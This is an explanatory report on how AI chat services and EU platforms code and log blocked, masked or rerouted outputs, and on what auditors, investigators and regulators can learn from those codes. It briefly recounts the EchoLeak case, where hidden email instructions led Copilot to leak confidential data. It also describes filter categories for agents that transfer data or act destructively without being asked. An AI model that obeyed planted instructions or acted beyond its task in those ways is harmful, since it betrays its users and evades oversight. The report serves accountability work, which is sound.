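# Reason codes for blocked and modified AI outputs: designing categories that support audit and accountability

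## What a reason code records and who reads it

Chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude use software to check what goes into their language models and what comes out. An *intervention* occurs when the service stops a request before there is any output, or blocks, cuts short, edits, replaces or reroutes the model's output. The service can log each intervention with a *reason code*, a value from a fixed list of reasons such as "self-harm" or "fraud".

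The list of reason codes is fixed so that software can count the values and people can compare them, which is hard to do with free text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes a refusal that carries both a category and a sentence of explanation. The guide tells developers to display the sentence but not to parse it in software, because the wording is not stable.

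Alongside the reason code, a record needs an *action code* to show what the service did, also chosen from a fixed list (blocked, masked, rerouted). Each *field* in the record holds the answer to one question and has its own list of allowed values. The *schema* defines the record's fields, the values each one allows and which ones a service has to fill in. Most lists of codes also have a *residual category*, a catch-all such as "other" for cases that fit no named value. (Anthropic's is called "general harms".) A reader learns very little from a case filed there, so a list of codes fails its purpose if most cases end up in that category.

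### Where a service can intervene

The earliest point is the prompt. A filter, usually a small model trained to classify text as harmful or harmless, reads the request and can stop it before the main model starts to respond. The prompt here includes more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of its chat service, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never wrote can set off a filter. Agents, which are AI systems that act by operating other software, add further points. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four points a filter can check: the user's input, the instruction an agent is about to send to a tool, the tool's reply, and the final output.

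A service can also step in while the model is writing. Language models produce text a small piece at a time, so a filter can check the text during generation and stop the answer partway. Anthropic's filters do this, and Anthropic advises developers to discard the unfinished text. OpenAI's filters can also do this for some customers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an error may arrive partway through an answer already appearing on the screen.

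Once an answer is complete, a service can filter it and edit it before the user sees it. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter for personal data sold by Amazon's cloud business. Developers can set it to block a text, mask the sensitive part, or only report what it found. Masking replaces the data with its type, so a phone number becomes the word PHONE. The report returned to the developer's software still contains the original number, so masking an answer does not remove personal data from the records about it.

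Finally, the model itself may decline a request of a kind it was trained to refuse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this *model-written refusal* from a *classifier refusal*, which a separate filter makes. A classifier refusal comes with a marker that software can detect, but a model-written refusal is ordinary text with no code attached, so it looks like any other answer to the software around the model. To log these refusals, a service has to find them some other way, for instance by having another model read the answers.

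When a filter flags a passage but the service delivers it unchanged, as Microsoft's "annotate" setting and Amazon's report-only setting both allow, that is a detection, not an intervention. A delay is not an intervention either. OpenAI runs extra checks on some biology and security requests, and an answer that passes arrives late. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Some model-written refusals also fall outside the definition. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, reproduces a taxonomy that separates refusals where the model *should not* comply from those where it *cannot*, for example because it is unable to produce images. A "cannot" refusal reflects a limit of the product, and counting it as an intervention would inflate the figures.

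### Three readers

People outside the company want these logs so that they can hold it to account. In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough on this definition, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Bovens gives the example of audit offices, which usually expose a failing and leave it to parliament to act.

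For intervention logs the actor is the company that runs the service, and three forums matter most.

An auditor checks whether a company applied its stated policy. NIST, the US standards agency, includes in its glossary entry for *audit* an independent review of records "to ensure compliance with established policies and operational procedures". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to verify the safety claims of companies that develop the most capable models, and to compare the companies' practice with their own stated policies, regulation and good industry practice. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing, and they call for automated monitoring between the deeper reviews. That is a practical argument for reason codes, which a program can monitor far more easily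 than prose. But a log of interventions contains only the cases where a filter acted, so an auditor needs other sources to find cases where it should have acted and did not.

An incident investigator needs to find out what happened in one case. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, along with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and a component identifier. Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that Copilot's safeguards had caught neither the malicious email nor the leak, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a genuine request or had recognised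 them as malicious and complied anyway. A reason code would not have settled that and cannot replace detailed logs, but it can show an investigator where in those logs to look.

A regulator usually asks many companies at once how many cases of each kind they had, as the EU already does with online platforms' decisions to restrict content. For these counts, it matters far more that companies mean the same thing by the same code and count the same unit than that the log describes any one case in detail. A regulator looking into a single complaint reads the log as an investigator would.

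Recording everything and handing it over may not satisfy every reader. Building on Bovens, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that the kind, level and format of information a proper account needs depend heavily on the forum receiving it, and that too much information, or the wrong kind, can hide a process as well as too little can. They note that companies sometimes obscure a process this way on purpose, and sometimes because they haven't thought about who will be reading.

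### One request, three interventions

In this invented case, a chat service runs two models, Model A and the weaker Model B, and two filters. The security filter reads Model A's answers as the model writes them and enforces a clause of the service's published usage policy that forbids help with breaking into computers. The personal-data filter reads finished answers from either model and enforces the service's privacy policy. The service shows an answer only when it is complete.

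1. At 14:02:10 on 3 November 2026 a user who looks after an office network asks Model A how attackers exploit a known flaw in an old file server, and how to check whether the office's server has the flaw.
2. At 14:02:14, when Model A has written 120 words, the security filter stops it. The service discards the 120 words, and the user never sees them.
3. At 14:02:15 the service sends the same question to Model B.
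4. At 14:02:23 Model B finishes its answer, which explains how to check for the flaw and repair it. The answer ends with the name and phone number of an engineer at the server's manufacturer.
5. At 14:02:24 the personal-data filter replaces the phone number with the word PHONE. The user then sees Model B's answer, with no notice that a different model wrote it.

Nobody has reviewed the case, so we don't know whether the security filter was right to stop Model A. The service's log has one line for the whole request, "blocked: policy".

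Most of this happens in real products. Anthropic's chat service re-runs some flagged security requests on a less capable model (called *fallback*), but it shows the user a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Amazon's filter masks phone numbers.

By the definition above, the request contains three interventions: the stop at step 2, the rerouting at step 3 and the masking at step 5. The stop and the rerouting count separately because either can change without the other. If the second model is overloaded, Anthropic's system for developers returns the refusal without making a second attempt, and users of the chat service can switch automatic rerouting off. In both cases, the stop leaves the user without an answer.

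"Blocked: policy" gives an action and a reason, so a program that checked only whether both fields were filled in would accept it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) distinguishes correct form from what he calls adequacy, which is whether the answers in a record are specific enough to use. He made 164 variants of three invented decision records, each with one defect, and ran a standard schema check on them. The check rejected the 51 variants that lacked a required top-level property and accepted the other 113, including some with an empty field where an answer should have been.

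Real labels are sometimes nearly as bare. Google's *Safety settings* explains that in one of the company's developer interfaces, the error code "safety" can mean that a filter blocked either the user's input or the model's response. OpenAI returns the same code, "cyber_policy", when it flags a single request and when it has suspended a customer's access. When El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two publications about the use of AI in the war in Gaza, it declined and at first cited only blocked content, without explaining who had blocked it or why. El Touny had to interpret the refusal and placed it in three categories at once: a developer's instruction, hazardous information and graphic material. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all supplied summaries.

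The auditor, one of the three readers of the invented line, starts from the clause about breaking into computers and wants to find every case in which the service applied it. "Policy" could refer to that clause or to the privacy policy, and the service applied both to this request. If the company also tells the public that it sends flagged security questions to a weaker model, the auditor cannot test the claim, because the line contains no reference to a second model.

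Suppose that a week later someone breaks into the office's file server, and the user's employer wants to know what advice the chat service gave. The investigator needs to find out which model wrote the advice, what Model A had already produced when the filter stopped it, and what the personal-data filter removed. The line contains none of this. Worse, anyone who reads "blocked" will wrongly assume that the user received no answer, and may drop the inquiry.

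The regulator has a different difficulty because this one request can be counted in four ways. The total is one if the company counts requests in which the service intervened, two if it counts filters that acted, three if it counts interventions, and zero if it counts requests that left the user without an answer. A company could defend any of these figures, and the regulator can't tell from "blocked: policy" which one the company has reported.

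## Codes that AI providers return today

Business software reaches the large AI providers' models through an *API*, an interface for programs. When a provider intervenes, its reply usually includes a code more specific than "blocked: policy". The business can log only what it receives, so these codes largely determine what an auditor can find out later.

No provider returns all six items that a full record would include. These are the action the service took; the *harm category* (the kind of harm the service flagged as possible); the *ground* (the law, published policy or commercial term it relied on); the stage where the problem lay (the prompt, the answer or a step between them); the severity of the problem; and the detector (the filter or model that made the decision).

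The lists below come from the providers' documentation as of early December 2026, except where another date appears. Most of the documentation pages are undated, so anyone who maps a log onto one of the lists should keep a dated copy.

### How software learns of a block

Every successful reply from Anthropic's API has a "stop_reason" field, which records why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for it. Six cover ordinary operation, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a tool call, and the other is "refusal". A refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the standard web code for success, so monitoring that counts failed requests misses it. In a batch job, where a developer submits many requests together, Anthropic also labels a refused item "succeeded".

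Microsoft returns an error (HTTP 400) when it blocks a prompt, but when it blocks an answer, it returns a reply whose "finish_reason" is "content_filter". OpenAI's *Get a model response*, a reference page for its Responses API, describes an error object with 21 possible codes and a separate field for incomplete answers, where "content_filter" is one of four reasons. One of Google's interfaces puts the reason inside the reply, while a newer one, the Interactions API, returns an error.

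Someone who compared these companies by their error rates would conclude that Anthropic's filters never refuse anything.

### What the lists contain

Anthropic has the shortest list. The category and the explanation, whose wording can change, come in an object called "stop_details". Anthropic defines five categories:

- "cyber": the request could enable cyber harm, such as writing malware.
- "bio": the request could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods.
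- "frontier_llm": the request could help someone develop a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
- "reasoning_extraction": the request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply.
- "general_harms": the request falls under some other area of the usage policy.

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger any of these codes except "reasoning_extraction". Under these definitions, refusals about suicide and fraud would both carry the code "general_harms".

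When a refusal doesn't map to a named category, the category and explanation are both null, meaning empty. Anthropic describes a null category as "a normal, permanent value, not a placeholder", so the list has two residual categories, null and "general_harms". A null shows only that a refusal occurred, without even the pointer to the usage policy that "general_harms" provides. A log that treats null as missing data and drops the row will lose real refusals, so Anthropic advises developers to detect refusals from "stop_reason" and not from the category.

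When Google's image models block a request, they can return a message that ends in an eight-digit support code, such as 56562880 for a violent image. Software has to extract the code from the message text before it can count how often each code occurs. Google publishes a table that maps 23 codes to 13 categories: child, celebrity, people or faces, sexual, violence, hate, toxic, vulgar, dangerous content, personal information, prohibited content, "other", and "celebrity or child". "Other" has three codes, one for prompts and two for images, and Google doesn't explain in the table how the two image codes differ.

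The "celebrity or child" code, 64151117, covers photorealistic pictures of a celebrity or a child that violate Google's safety policies, so an auditor interested in child safety cannot use it to separate pictures of children from fake pictures of film stars. The plain "child" code doesn't help much either. It means that a filter found a child where the developer's settings or permissions don't allow one, so an ordinary family picture could trigger it.

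Google's codes also do not match its rules. The same page lists the uses that Google's policy forbids, including violent extremism, self-harm and harassment, but none of these has its own support code. A blocked self-harm request must fall under another heading, perhaps "dangerous content" or "prohibited content". Auditors tend to start from a rule, but for the self-harm rule they have no code number to search for.

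For Gemini, Google's main family of language models, Google's *GenerateContentResponse* gives 17 finish reasons, which apply to answers, and eight block reasons, which apply to prompts. Nine of the finish reasons indicate an intervention:

- safety, prohibited content and recitation (repeating a source's text), each with a second version for images;
- a term on a blocklist;
- sensitive personal information;
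- a block by Model Armor, a separate screening product that Google sells.

Five more codes are normal endings or malfunctions, and the remaining three are "other", "image other" and "unspecified". The block reasons are safety, blocklist, prohibited content, Model Armor, image safety, jailbreak (an attempt to bypass a model's safety rules), "other" and "unspecified". Google's examples for "other" are prompts in an unsupported language and prompts with "other harmful content". A harmless question in an unsupported language can therefore be logged under the same code as a dangerous one.

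The Interactions API fixes that problem by giving language its own code. Google defines 11 codes for blocked generation in this API, but none covers jailbreaks or Model Armor, and the list adds a new catch-all code, "content_blocked", for unspecified policy reasons. Google's *Vertex AI V1 API*, the documentation for one of the company's code libraries, last updated on 8 May 2026, has a third list, with five block reasons and none for Model Armor, image safety or jailbreaks. Because the lists differ, the number of recorded jailbreak blocks could fall to zero when a developer changes interfaces.

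Amazon has a smaller version of the same problem. Its Bedrock service, through which customers use models from several companies, offers a set of filters called Guardrails. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* defines six types of content: insults, hate, sexual, violence, misconduct and prompt attack. AWS's *ContentPolicyFilter* describes how GuardDuty, Amazon's security-monitoring service, reports the same filters, and it adds a seventh type, jailbreak. A jailbreak is surely one kind of prompt attack, so a case could fit either type, and totals from the two lists may not match.

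Microsoft lists twelve risks in Foundry. Four are kinds of harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Most of the others concern different problems, including attacks on the model, copyrighted text and code, personal data, and agents that stray from their task.

Most of OpenAI's 21 error codes cover server faults and unreadable image files rather than policy. Three name a policy: "bio_policy", "image_content_policy_violation" and "misalignment_policy_violation". The list omits "cyber_policy", although OpenAI tells developers elsewhere to expect it. If a developer copied the list into a log's schema, the schema would lack a code that OpenAI returns.

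"Misalignment_policy_violation" is unusual because it seems to concern what the model was doing rather than what the user asked for. OpenAI divides it into unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity and "other", and puts "potentially" before the first three. Software must also accept values that aren't on the list yet. This is sensible for a new kind of check, but it means an auditor can't assume that the same four values applied all year.

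In the invented case of the network administrator, a filter stopped the answer to a question about a flaw in a file server. The five companies would report this block differently. Anthropic would return "cyber" and OpenAI "cyber_policy". Google has no finish reason for computer security, so it would presumably return "safety" or "prohibited content". The closest of Amazon's six types is misconduct. None of Microsoft's twelve risks fits, because its attack categories cover attacks on the model itself. If a regulator asked all five companies how many hacking requests they had blocked, only Anthropic and OpenAI could give a count, and OpenAI's would include errors sent to customers whose access it had suspended.

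### Prompt or answer

The stage shows whose conduct is in question. If a filter flags the prompt, the issue is what the user asked for or what was in a web page or file given to the model. If the prompt passes but the filter flags the answer, the model may have produced something the user never wanted.

Google's support codes usually show whether the problem was in the prompt or the image. Hate in a prompt is 57734940 and hate in an image is 22137204, and most other categories also have separate codes for the two. Four categories, such as personal information, apply only to prompts, and the one for people or faces applies only to images. Only "celebrity or child" uses the same code for both. In the Gemini API, the field shows which stage a reason applies to, because block reasons describe prompts and finish reasons describe answers. The Interactions API puts both in one list of errors that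 doesn't distinguish between them.

Microsoft returns filter results for prompts and answers in separate parts of the reply. *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, which documents the older version of the Foundry portal, shows a sample in which the filters rate both the prompt and the answer in each category. An auditor can use a log of these results to see that a violent answer followed an innocent question.

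Anthropic returns no field for the stage at which a refusal occurred. Software can work out from the number of words produced whether the refusal came before any output or partway through. But the word count doesn't identify the cause, because a filter that stops an answer after 50 words may have reacted to those words, the prompt or both.

OpenAI's text API has no such field on its errors either, but its image API apparently does. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error with the code "moderation_blocked", the category "sexual" and a field called "moderation_stage" with the value "output". The user had requested six images and received none. The user also reports that the API sometimes returns fewer images than requested, with no field to explain why the others are missing. If this one developer's account is right, some of OpenAI's interventions on images leave no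 code, and the only sign of them is the missing images.

### Severity, confidence and action

Microsoft's annotations record severity and filtering separately, while many logs combine them. For each of the four kinds of harmful content, one field gives the severity (safe, low, medium or high) and another shows whether Microsoft filtered the text. A passage can therefore be marked medium severity and "filtered: false", which means that the filter detected it but the service let it through. If one code such as "violence blocked" recorded both facts, nobody could count the medium-severity passages that reached users.

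Other detectors, such as the one for copyrighted code, return "detected" instead of a severity. Developers can run them in filter mode, which blocks what they find, or in annotate mode, which only reports it. In Microsoft's sample, the code detector found code from a public repository and returned a link to the source and its licence, but did not change the answer. Results for personal data have a third field, "redacted", which shows whether the service edited an answer rather than blocking it.

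Annotations give an auditor more information than a log of interventions, because they also cover cases where a filter found something and the service did nothing. According to Microsoft, even text rated "safe" gets a label, so an auditor can calculate what share of all rated text the service filtered. Text that the filter wrongly rated safe still goes unnoticed unless someone reads a sample. In the newer Foundry, annotate mode is available for models but not for agents, where a control that detects a risk always blocks.

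The annotation doesn't include the threshold, which the developer sets. Without it, nobody can tell whether "medium, not filtered" was a choice or a fault. The threshold names are also misleading. By Microsoft's own descriptions, the "low" setting flags everything from low severity upwards, and the "high" setting flags only the worst content. That makes "low" the most restrictive setting, but Microsoft calls it the least restrictive and calls "high" the most restrictive. An auditor would do better to check which severities the service filtered in practice than to rely on the label.

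Amazon's scale looks similar to Microsoft's but measures confidence rather than severity. Its filters grade each statement as none, low, medium or high in every category, based on how confident the filter is that the statement belongs there. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* gives the example of a statement that rates high for hate, medium for violence, low for insults and none for sexual content. A mild but unmistakable insult should rate high on Amazon's scale and low on Microsoft's. Merging the two companies' figures under a heading like "high-risk content" would therefore mix confidence ratings with severity ratings.

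Unlike Microsoft's annotation, Amazon's filter record includes the strength at which the developer set the filter. Its action field has two values, "BLOCKED" and "NONE". AWS lets developers choose to take no action and still receive the detection in a diagnostic trace, so "NONE" can mean either that the filter found nothing or that it found something and the service let it pass. An optional field called "detected" shows which of these happened. When that field is absent, the reader has to guess from the confidence level. If the developer has turned off checks on answers, no entry appears for them, so a missing entry doesn't show that the answer was harmless.

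Google provides the most detailed ratings. Its Gemini API gives each harm category a probability and a severity, each as a level and a score, and a flag that shows whether the rating caused the block. If a filter detects a minor in a generated image, Google replaces any looser threshold the developer chose and records the override in a separate field. This is one of the few places where a provider records which setting applied.

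OpenAI offers graded scores through a separate moderation service, which developers can run on a request and its answer. The service scores 13 categories from 0 to 1, again for confidence, and the developer decides what to block. A zero can mean that the content wasn't checked, because several categories, including sexual content involving minors, work only on text and automatically score zero for an image sent without text. Another field lists the types of input that each score covers, and a log that omits it will show unchecked images as harmless. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the scores, so a score of 0.8 in January may not mean the same as 0.8 in June.

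An action field may also record a block that did not take effect. When OpenAI's checks detect something like an unintended data transfer by an agent, a developer can retrieve an alert about it. *Retrieve a safety alert* explains that the alert's "request_paused" field shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but warns that this "does not confirm that response execution stopped". An investigator therefore cannot treat "request_paused: true" as proof that the data never left. The alert's "reason" field adds nothing to the error type, since OpenAI derives one from the other, and it is empty for requests under an agreement that OpenAI keeps no customer data.

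Some actions apply to a person rather than a single request. OpenAI blocks individual users whom it suspects of dangerous biological or chemical work and returns a distinct error, "identifier blocked", for their later requests. Auditors can therefore use a log to distinguish refused requests from blocked users for biology, but not for security, where "cyber_policy" covers both.

### The rule and the filter behind the decision

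The ground for the decision is the weakest part of every record, because none of the codes comes with a policy clause number or the version of the policy in force that day.

Codes that do show the ground for a block are usually mixed in with the harm categories. Anthropic's "frontier_llm" is based on a commercial term but appears in the same list as "bio" and "cyber". A count of "harms prevented" across all five categories would therefore include requests that Anthropic refused in order to protect its business. Google's "child" and "people or faces" codes depend partly on settings in the developer's request, so the rule behind such a block may be the developer's rather than Google's. OpenAI's codes end in "policy" but don't identify which passage of the policy applies.

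OpenAI lets approved security professionals use its models under looser rules, and each API response records which access programme applied: "standard", "daybreak_blue" or "daybreak_red". If OpenAI answers a question for one customer and blocks it for another, an auditor can check whether they were on different programmes before calling the treatment inconsistent.

Google's list of finish reasons includes "Model Armor" and "blocklist", which identify the tool that acted, and "safety", which describes the problem. The field holds only one value, so when Model Armor blocks hateful text, the finish reason names the product but doesn't record that the text was hateful. AWS avoids this by using separate fields in *BedrockGuardrailDetails* for the overall action, an identifier for the set of filters that acted, and a list of up to ten filters that matched. Anthropic's "refusal" indicates that a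 safety classifier made the decision, but not which classifier or version.

### Refusals that carry no code

All these codes come from filters and other checks around the model. Anthropic also returns an ordinary error when a request fails its input or copyright checks, but it returns refusals written by the model as standard text. Refusals by Google's image models also lack a code of their own. The model usually replies that it can't generate unsafe images, and the finish reason is "STOP", the value for any answer that ends normally.

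A count of codes misses all of these, and the size of the error can change over time. Suppose a service refuses 10,000 requests in March, 6,000 because a filter blocked the answer, which produces a code, and 4,000 because the model declined, which doesn't. In April the company retrains the model, which now declines 3,000 of the requests whose answers the filter used to block. The service still refuses 10,000 requests, but the number of coded refusals falls from 6,000 to 3,000. A reader of the company's statistics would think the service was refusing half as many requests as before.

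OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a separate "refusal" value that lets software detect when a model has declined. Structured Outputs makes a model's answers fit a schema supplied by the developer, and a refusal written in prose wouldn't fit one. The Responses API now has a content type for refusals, which holds the model's explanation as free text, so software can count these refusals but can't sort them by reason. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* presents the marker as a benefit of that feature, so an auditor would want to test whether it also appears reliably when a model declines in an ordinary chat.

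OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe-completion training, which moves away from a plain choice between complying and refusing. A model trained this way may answer the harmless part of a question and leave out the rest. No content type in the API marks an answer as partial in this sense, and it isn't obvious that every such omission should count as a refusal.

Moderation scores don't reliably identify refusals either. OpenAI warns that a refusal that discusses the harmful subject can itself be flagged by the moderation model, so a log that relied on these flags could record a harmful answer about weapons when the model had refused to describe one. If a service uses another model to label refusals, the log should store those labels separately from the codes that a filter returned, because the labels are estimates.

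### The records compared

The table covers filter interventions as the providers' documentation described them in early December 2026. The row for OpenAI's image error is based only on the forum post.

| System | Action | Harm category | Ground | Stage | Severity | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, classifier refusals | Yes, "refusal" | Three of the five categories; can be null | Only where the category implies it | No field; output length gives the timing | No | No |
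| Google, image support codes | Implied by the error | Yes, with "other" and one merged category | Partly, where settings apply | Yes, except "celebrity or child" | No | No |
| Google, Gemini API | Yes, a "blocked" flag on each rating | Yes, in the ratings | No, apart from one threshold override | Yes | Yes, plus probability | Only Model Armor and blocklist |
| Google, Interactions API | Implied by the error | Broad reasons only | No | No | No | Only blocklist |
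| Microsoft, annotations | Yes, "filtered" and "redacted" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for four categories | By type of detector |
| AWS, Guardrails content filters | Yes, "BLOCKED" or "NONE" | Yes, six types | No, but includes filter strength | Not in the filter's own entry | No; confidence instead | Identifier in the GuardDuty record |
| OpenAI, Responses API | Implied by the error or "content_filter" | A few policy areas | Policy area, no clause | Only for unfinished answers | No | No |
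| *API Issue*, OpenAI image error | Yes, "moderation_blocked" | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

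## The EU database of moderation decisions as a test of one code list

AI providers each write their own list of codes, so their documentation can't show what happens when many companies have to share one. Online platforms in the EU have shared one since September 2023. When a social network, marketplace or app store restricts something a user has posted, it files a record in a public database, using the same schema as every other platform. On 16 November 2026 the database listed more than 4.7 billion records, according to Brandes, and visitors could filter them by 396 platforms. Most of the records concern posts, adverts and product listings, and whether the law behind the database covers chatbot output is a separate question. But like an AI service that logs its interventions, the platforms have to describe an enormous number of decisions, many of them automatic, with a short list of fixed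 values.

### What the law requires

The law calls each record a *statement of reasons*. Two articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets the EU's rules for online services, deal with it. Article 17 is for the user. If a hosting service restricts a user's content or account because it considers the content illegal or a breach of its terms and conditions, it has to tell the user why. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, summarise what the statement must include at a minimum:

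- the restriction, where it applies and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances, including whether somebody reported the content or the service found it on its own initiative;
- whether the service used automated means to detect the content or to decide what to do about it;
- for illegal content, the law in question and why the content falls under it;
- for a breach of terms, the clause in question and why the content falls under it;
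- how the user can contest the decision.

The statement must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the law sets no benchmark for this, so each platform decides how much detail is enough.

Article 24(5) also requires online platforms to send their statements to the European Commission without undue delay and without personal data. The Commission publishes them in a machine-readable database. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, began submitting statements when the database opened on 25 September 2023. Other platforms, except small ones, have had the same duty since 17 February 2024.

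Some decisions never reach the database. In *Rushing to Launch the EU's Platform Database Experiment*, a July 2023 article about the draft schema, Keller notes that the law exempts deceptive bulk advertising (roughly, spam) and government-ordered removals. Platforms also don't have to report how an appeal ended. Keller compares the database to a collection of first-instance court rulings without the appeal decisions. The schema still has no field for appeals, so a platform that reverses a decision has nowhere to record that the original reason was wrong.

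### The fields of a statement

The schema has 35 fields, and the European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the allowed values for each. The table shows the main fields, filled in for an invented case where a marketplace removes a listing for nicotine liquid because its terms forbid the sale.

| Field | Required? | Allowed values | The nicotine listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction (four fields: visibility, payments, service, account) | At least one of the four | Fixed lists, such as removed, disabled, demoted, labelled, suspended | Visibility: removed |
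| Decision ground | Yes | Illegal content, or content incompatible with the terms | Incompatible with the terms |
| Clause or law relied on, with an explanation | Yes, for the chosen ground | Free text | "Prohibited items policy, section 4. The listing offers nicotine liquid." |
| Category | Yes, exactly one | 16 values | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products |
| Additional category | No | The same 16 values | Blank |
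| Keywords | No | A longer fixed list; several allowed | Prohibited or restricted products |
| Facts and circumstances | Yes | Free text, up to 5,000 characters | "A filter matched the title and a moderator confirmed the match." |
| Source | Yes | A user's notice under the DSA, an official "trusted flagger", another notification, or the platform's own initiative | Own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes or no | Yes |
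| Automated decision | Yes | Fully, partially or not automated | Partially |

In some ways this structure is better than any of the AI providers' codes. An auditor can count removals separately from demotions, and legal grounds separately from contractual ones. Anthropic's single list, which mixes kinds of harm with a commercial term, doesn't allow that. But the schema has no field for severity or for the specific filter that acted.

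The required category gives most of the information about a decision's subject. Fourteen of its 16 values name a subject, such as self-harm, animal welfare, or scams and fraud. The other two are residual: "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and a value for reports in which the person complaining didn't specify what was illegal. Ranucci and colleagues count 17 because they include a third residual value, "not captured by any high-level category". The European Commission did not list that value in August 2026. The closest entry was a keyword, "not captured by any other keyword", so 16 appears to be correct.

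### What the 99.8% figure measures

The best-known finding about the database is that nearly all statements cite the platform's own terms and conditions rather than the law. Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of 131 million statements relied on the terms and 0.2% on the law. Their sample covered every platform that was reporting from 19 to 28 November 2023. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, found the same split in 156 million statements that eight social networks submitted between 25 September and 25 November 2023.

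Both results describe the decision ground, which has only two values. Drolsbach and Pröllochs also report the category, which is a separate field. In their data, 49.06% of statements were in the category "scope of platform service", which the Commission has since renamed "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Illegal or harmful speech accounted for 28.50%, pornography or sexualised content for 8.77%, and violence for 6.70%. The remaining ten categories together accounted for 6.97%.

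Ranucci and colleagues confuse the two fields when they write, citing Kaushal and colleagues, that over 99.8% of statements use the residual category. This error makes the category field look almost empty of information. A platform can rely on its terms and still choose a specific category, as the marketplace does with the nicotine listing, and about half of the social-media statements had a category more specific than the residual one.

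TikTok supplied 64% of the statements behind the 49% figure, so the figure largely reflects TikTok's decisions. The old category also had some specific content: nudity, goods that a platform doesn't allow, and rules about age, language and geography. The figure may understate the residual share today, because the current list has no category for pornography and "adult sexual material" is now a keyword under "other violation". A platform that removes lawful pornography may have nowhere else to put it.

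Keller gives a practical reason why platforms hardly ever cite the law. A platform's terms usually forbid much more than the law does, and the company trains its moderators to apply the terms, which are simpler and the same everywhere. Lawyers get involved only when the terms allow something that a national law might forbid. If a post already breaks the terms, a legal opinion changes nothing for the user or the platform. The draft schema would have required platforms to state, for every breach of terms, whether the content was also illegal. Keller objected that this would mean legal review of billions of items, and the final version made the answer optional.

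Kaushal and colleagues are more critical. They argue that users can't easily foresee what a platform will remove because it can change its terms whenever it likes, and that the database ends up with very little information about illegal content. Both points seem fair, but "breach of terms" is the true ground for most of these decisions, so the 99.8% figure is not a sign of careless reporting.

The ground field clearly failed in one case. X, formerly Twitter, reported that all its decisions concerned illegal content, but Kaushal and colleagues found that it cited "NsfwAdultContent" as the law in 47% of cases and "NsfwViolenceGore" in 25%. These look like labels from X's own policy system, so even the tiny share of decisions in the database reported as illegal content probably includes breaches of terms.

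### What platforms put in the other fields

Two later studies covered a longer period. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the same eight social networks filed in the first 100 days, up to 2 January 2024, and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, collected 439 million statements up to 25 January 2024. The four studies agree on most points, as expected, because they largely count the same records. All four end within four months of the launch, and none includes the smaller platforms that joined in February 2024.

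Platforms mostly left the optional fields blank. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found a second category in fewer than 0.001% of statements. According to Trujillo and colleagues, only four of the eight networks used keywords. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, which used none, filed 77% of the statements. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its statements, but it was always "other", with a note that the company's "mapping has not yet been completed". About 88% of Pinterest's statements had a keyword, usually "adult sexual material". X always gave a keyword, but in 43% of its statements it was "other".

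None of the eight networks reported the language of the content. Trujillo and colleagues presume the networks left it out because the field was optional, since platforms already detect language to sell targeted adverts. Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com did fill in the field, so reporting the language at scale is possible. Without this data from the networks, Papaevangelou and Votta couldn't find out whether automated moderation treats some of Europe's languages differently. The country field was a poor substitute, because 99.13% of decisions applied across the whole EU or the wider European Economic Area.

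Platforms also chose "other" when a more specific value was available. In the sample of Kaushal and colleagues, 8% of visibility restrictions had the value "other" and only 0.08% had "demoted". The text accompanying most of the "other" cases read "limited distribution" or "not eligible for recommendation", which sounds like demotion. Drolsbach and Pröllochs therefore matched such phrases to the named actions in their own data. After that, demotion made up a quarter of all actions and "other" made up 0.36%. An analyst who counted only the codes would have missed one of the most common actions social networks take on posts.

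Sometimes "other" was the only accurate choice. More than half of Facebook's and Instagram's statements gave the content type as "other", and the text showed that all of these concerned accounts. The schema had no value for accounts, and it still has none. The content date field is also ambiguous, because it can hold either the date of a post or the date a user registered. Trujillo and colleagues therefore could not tell whether Facebook's long delays before acting reflected slow moderation or old accounts.

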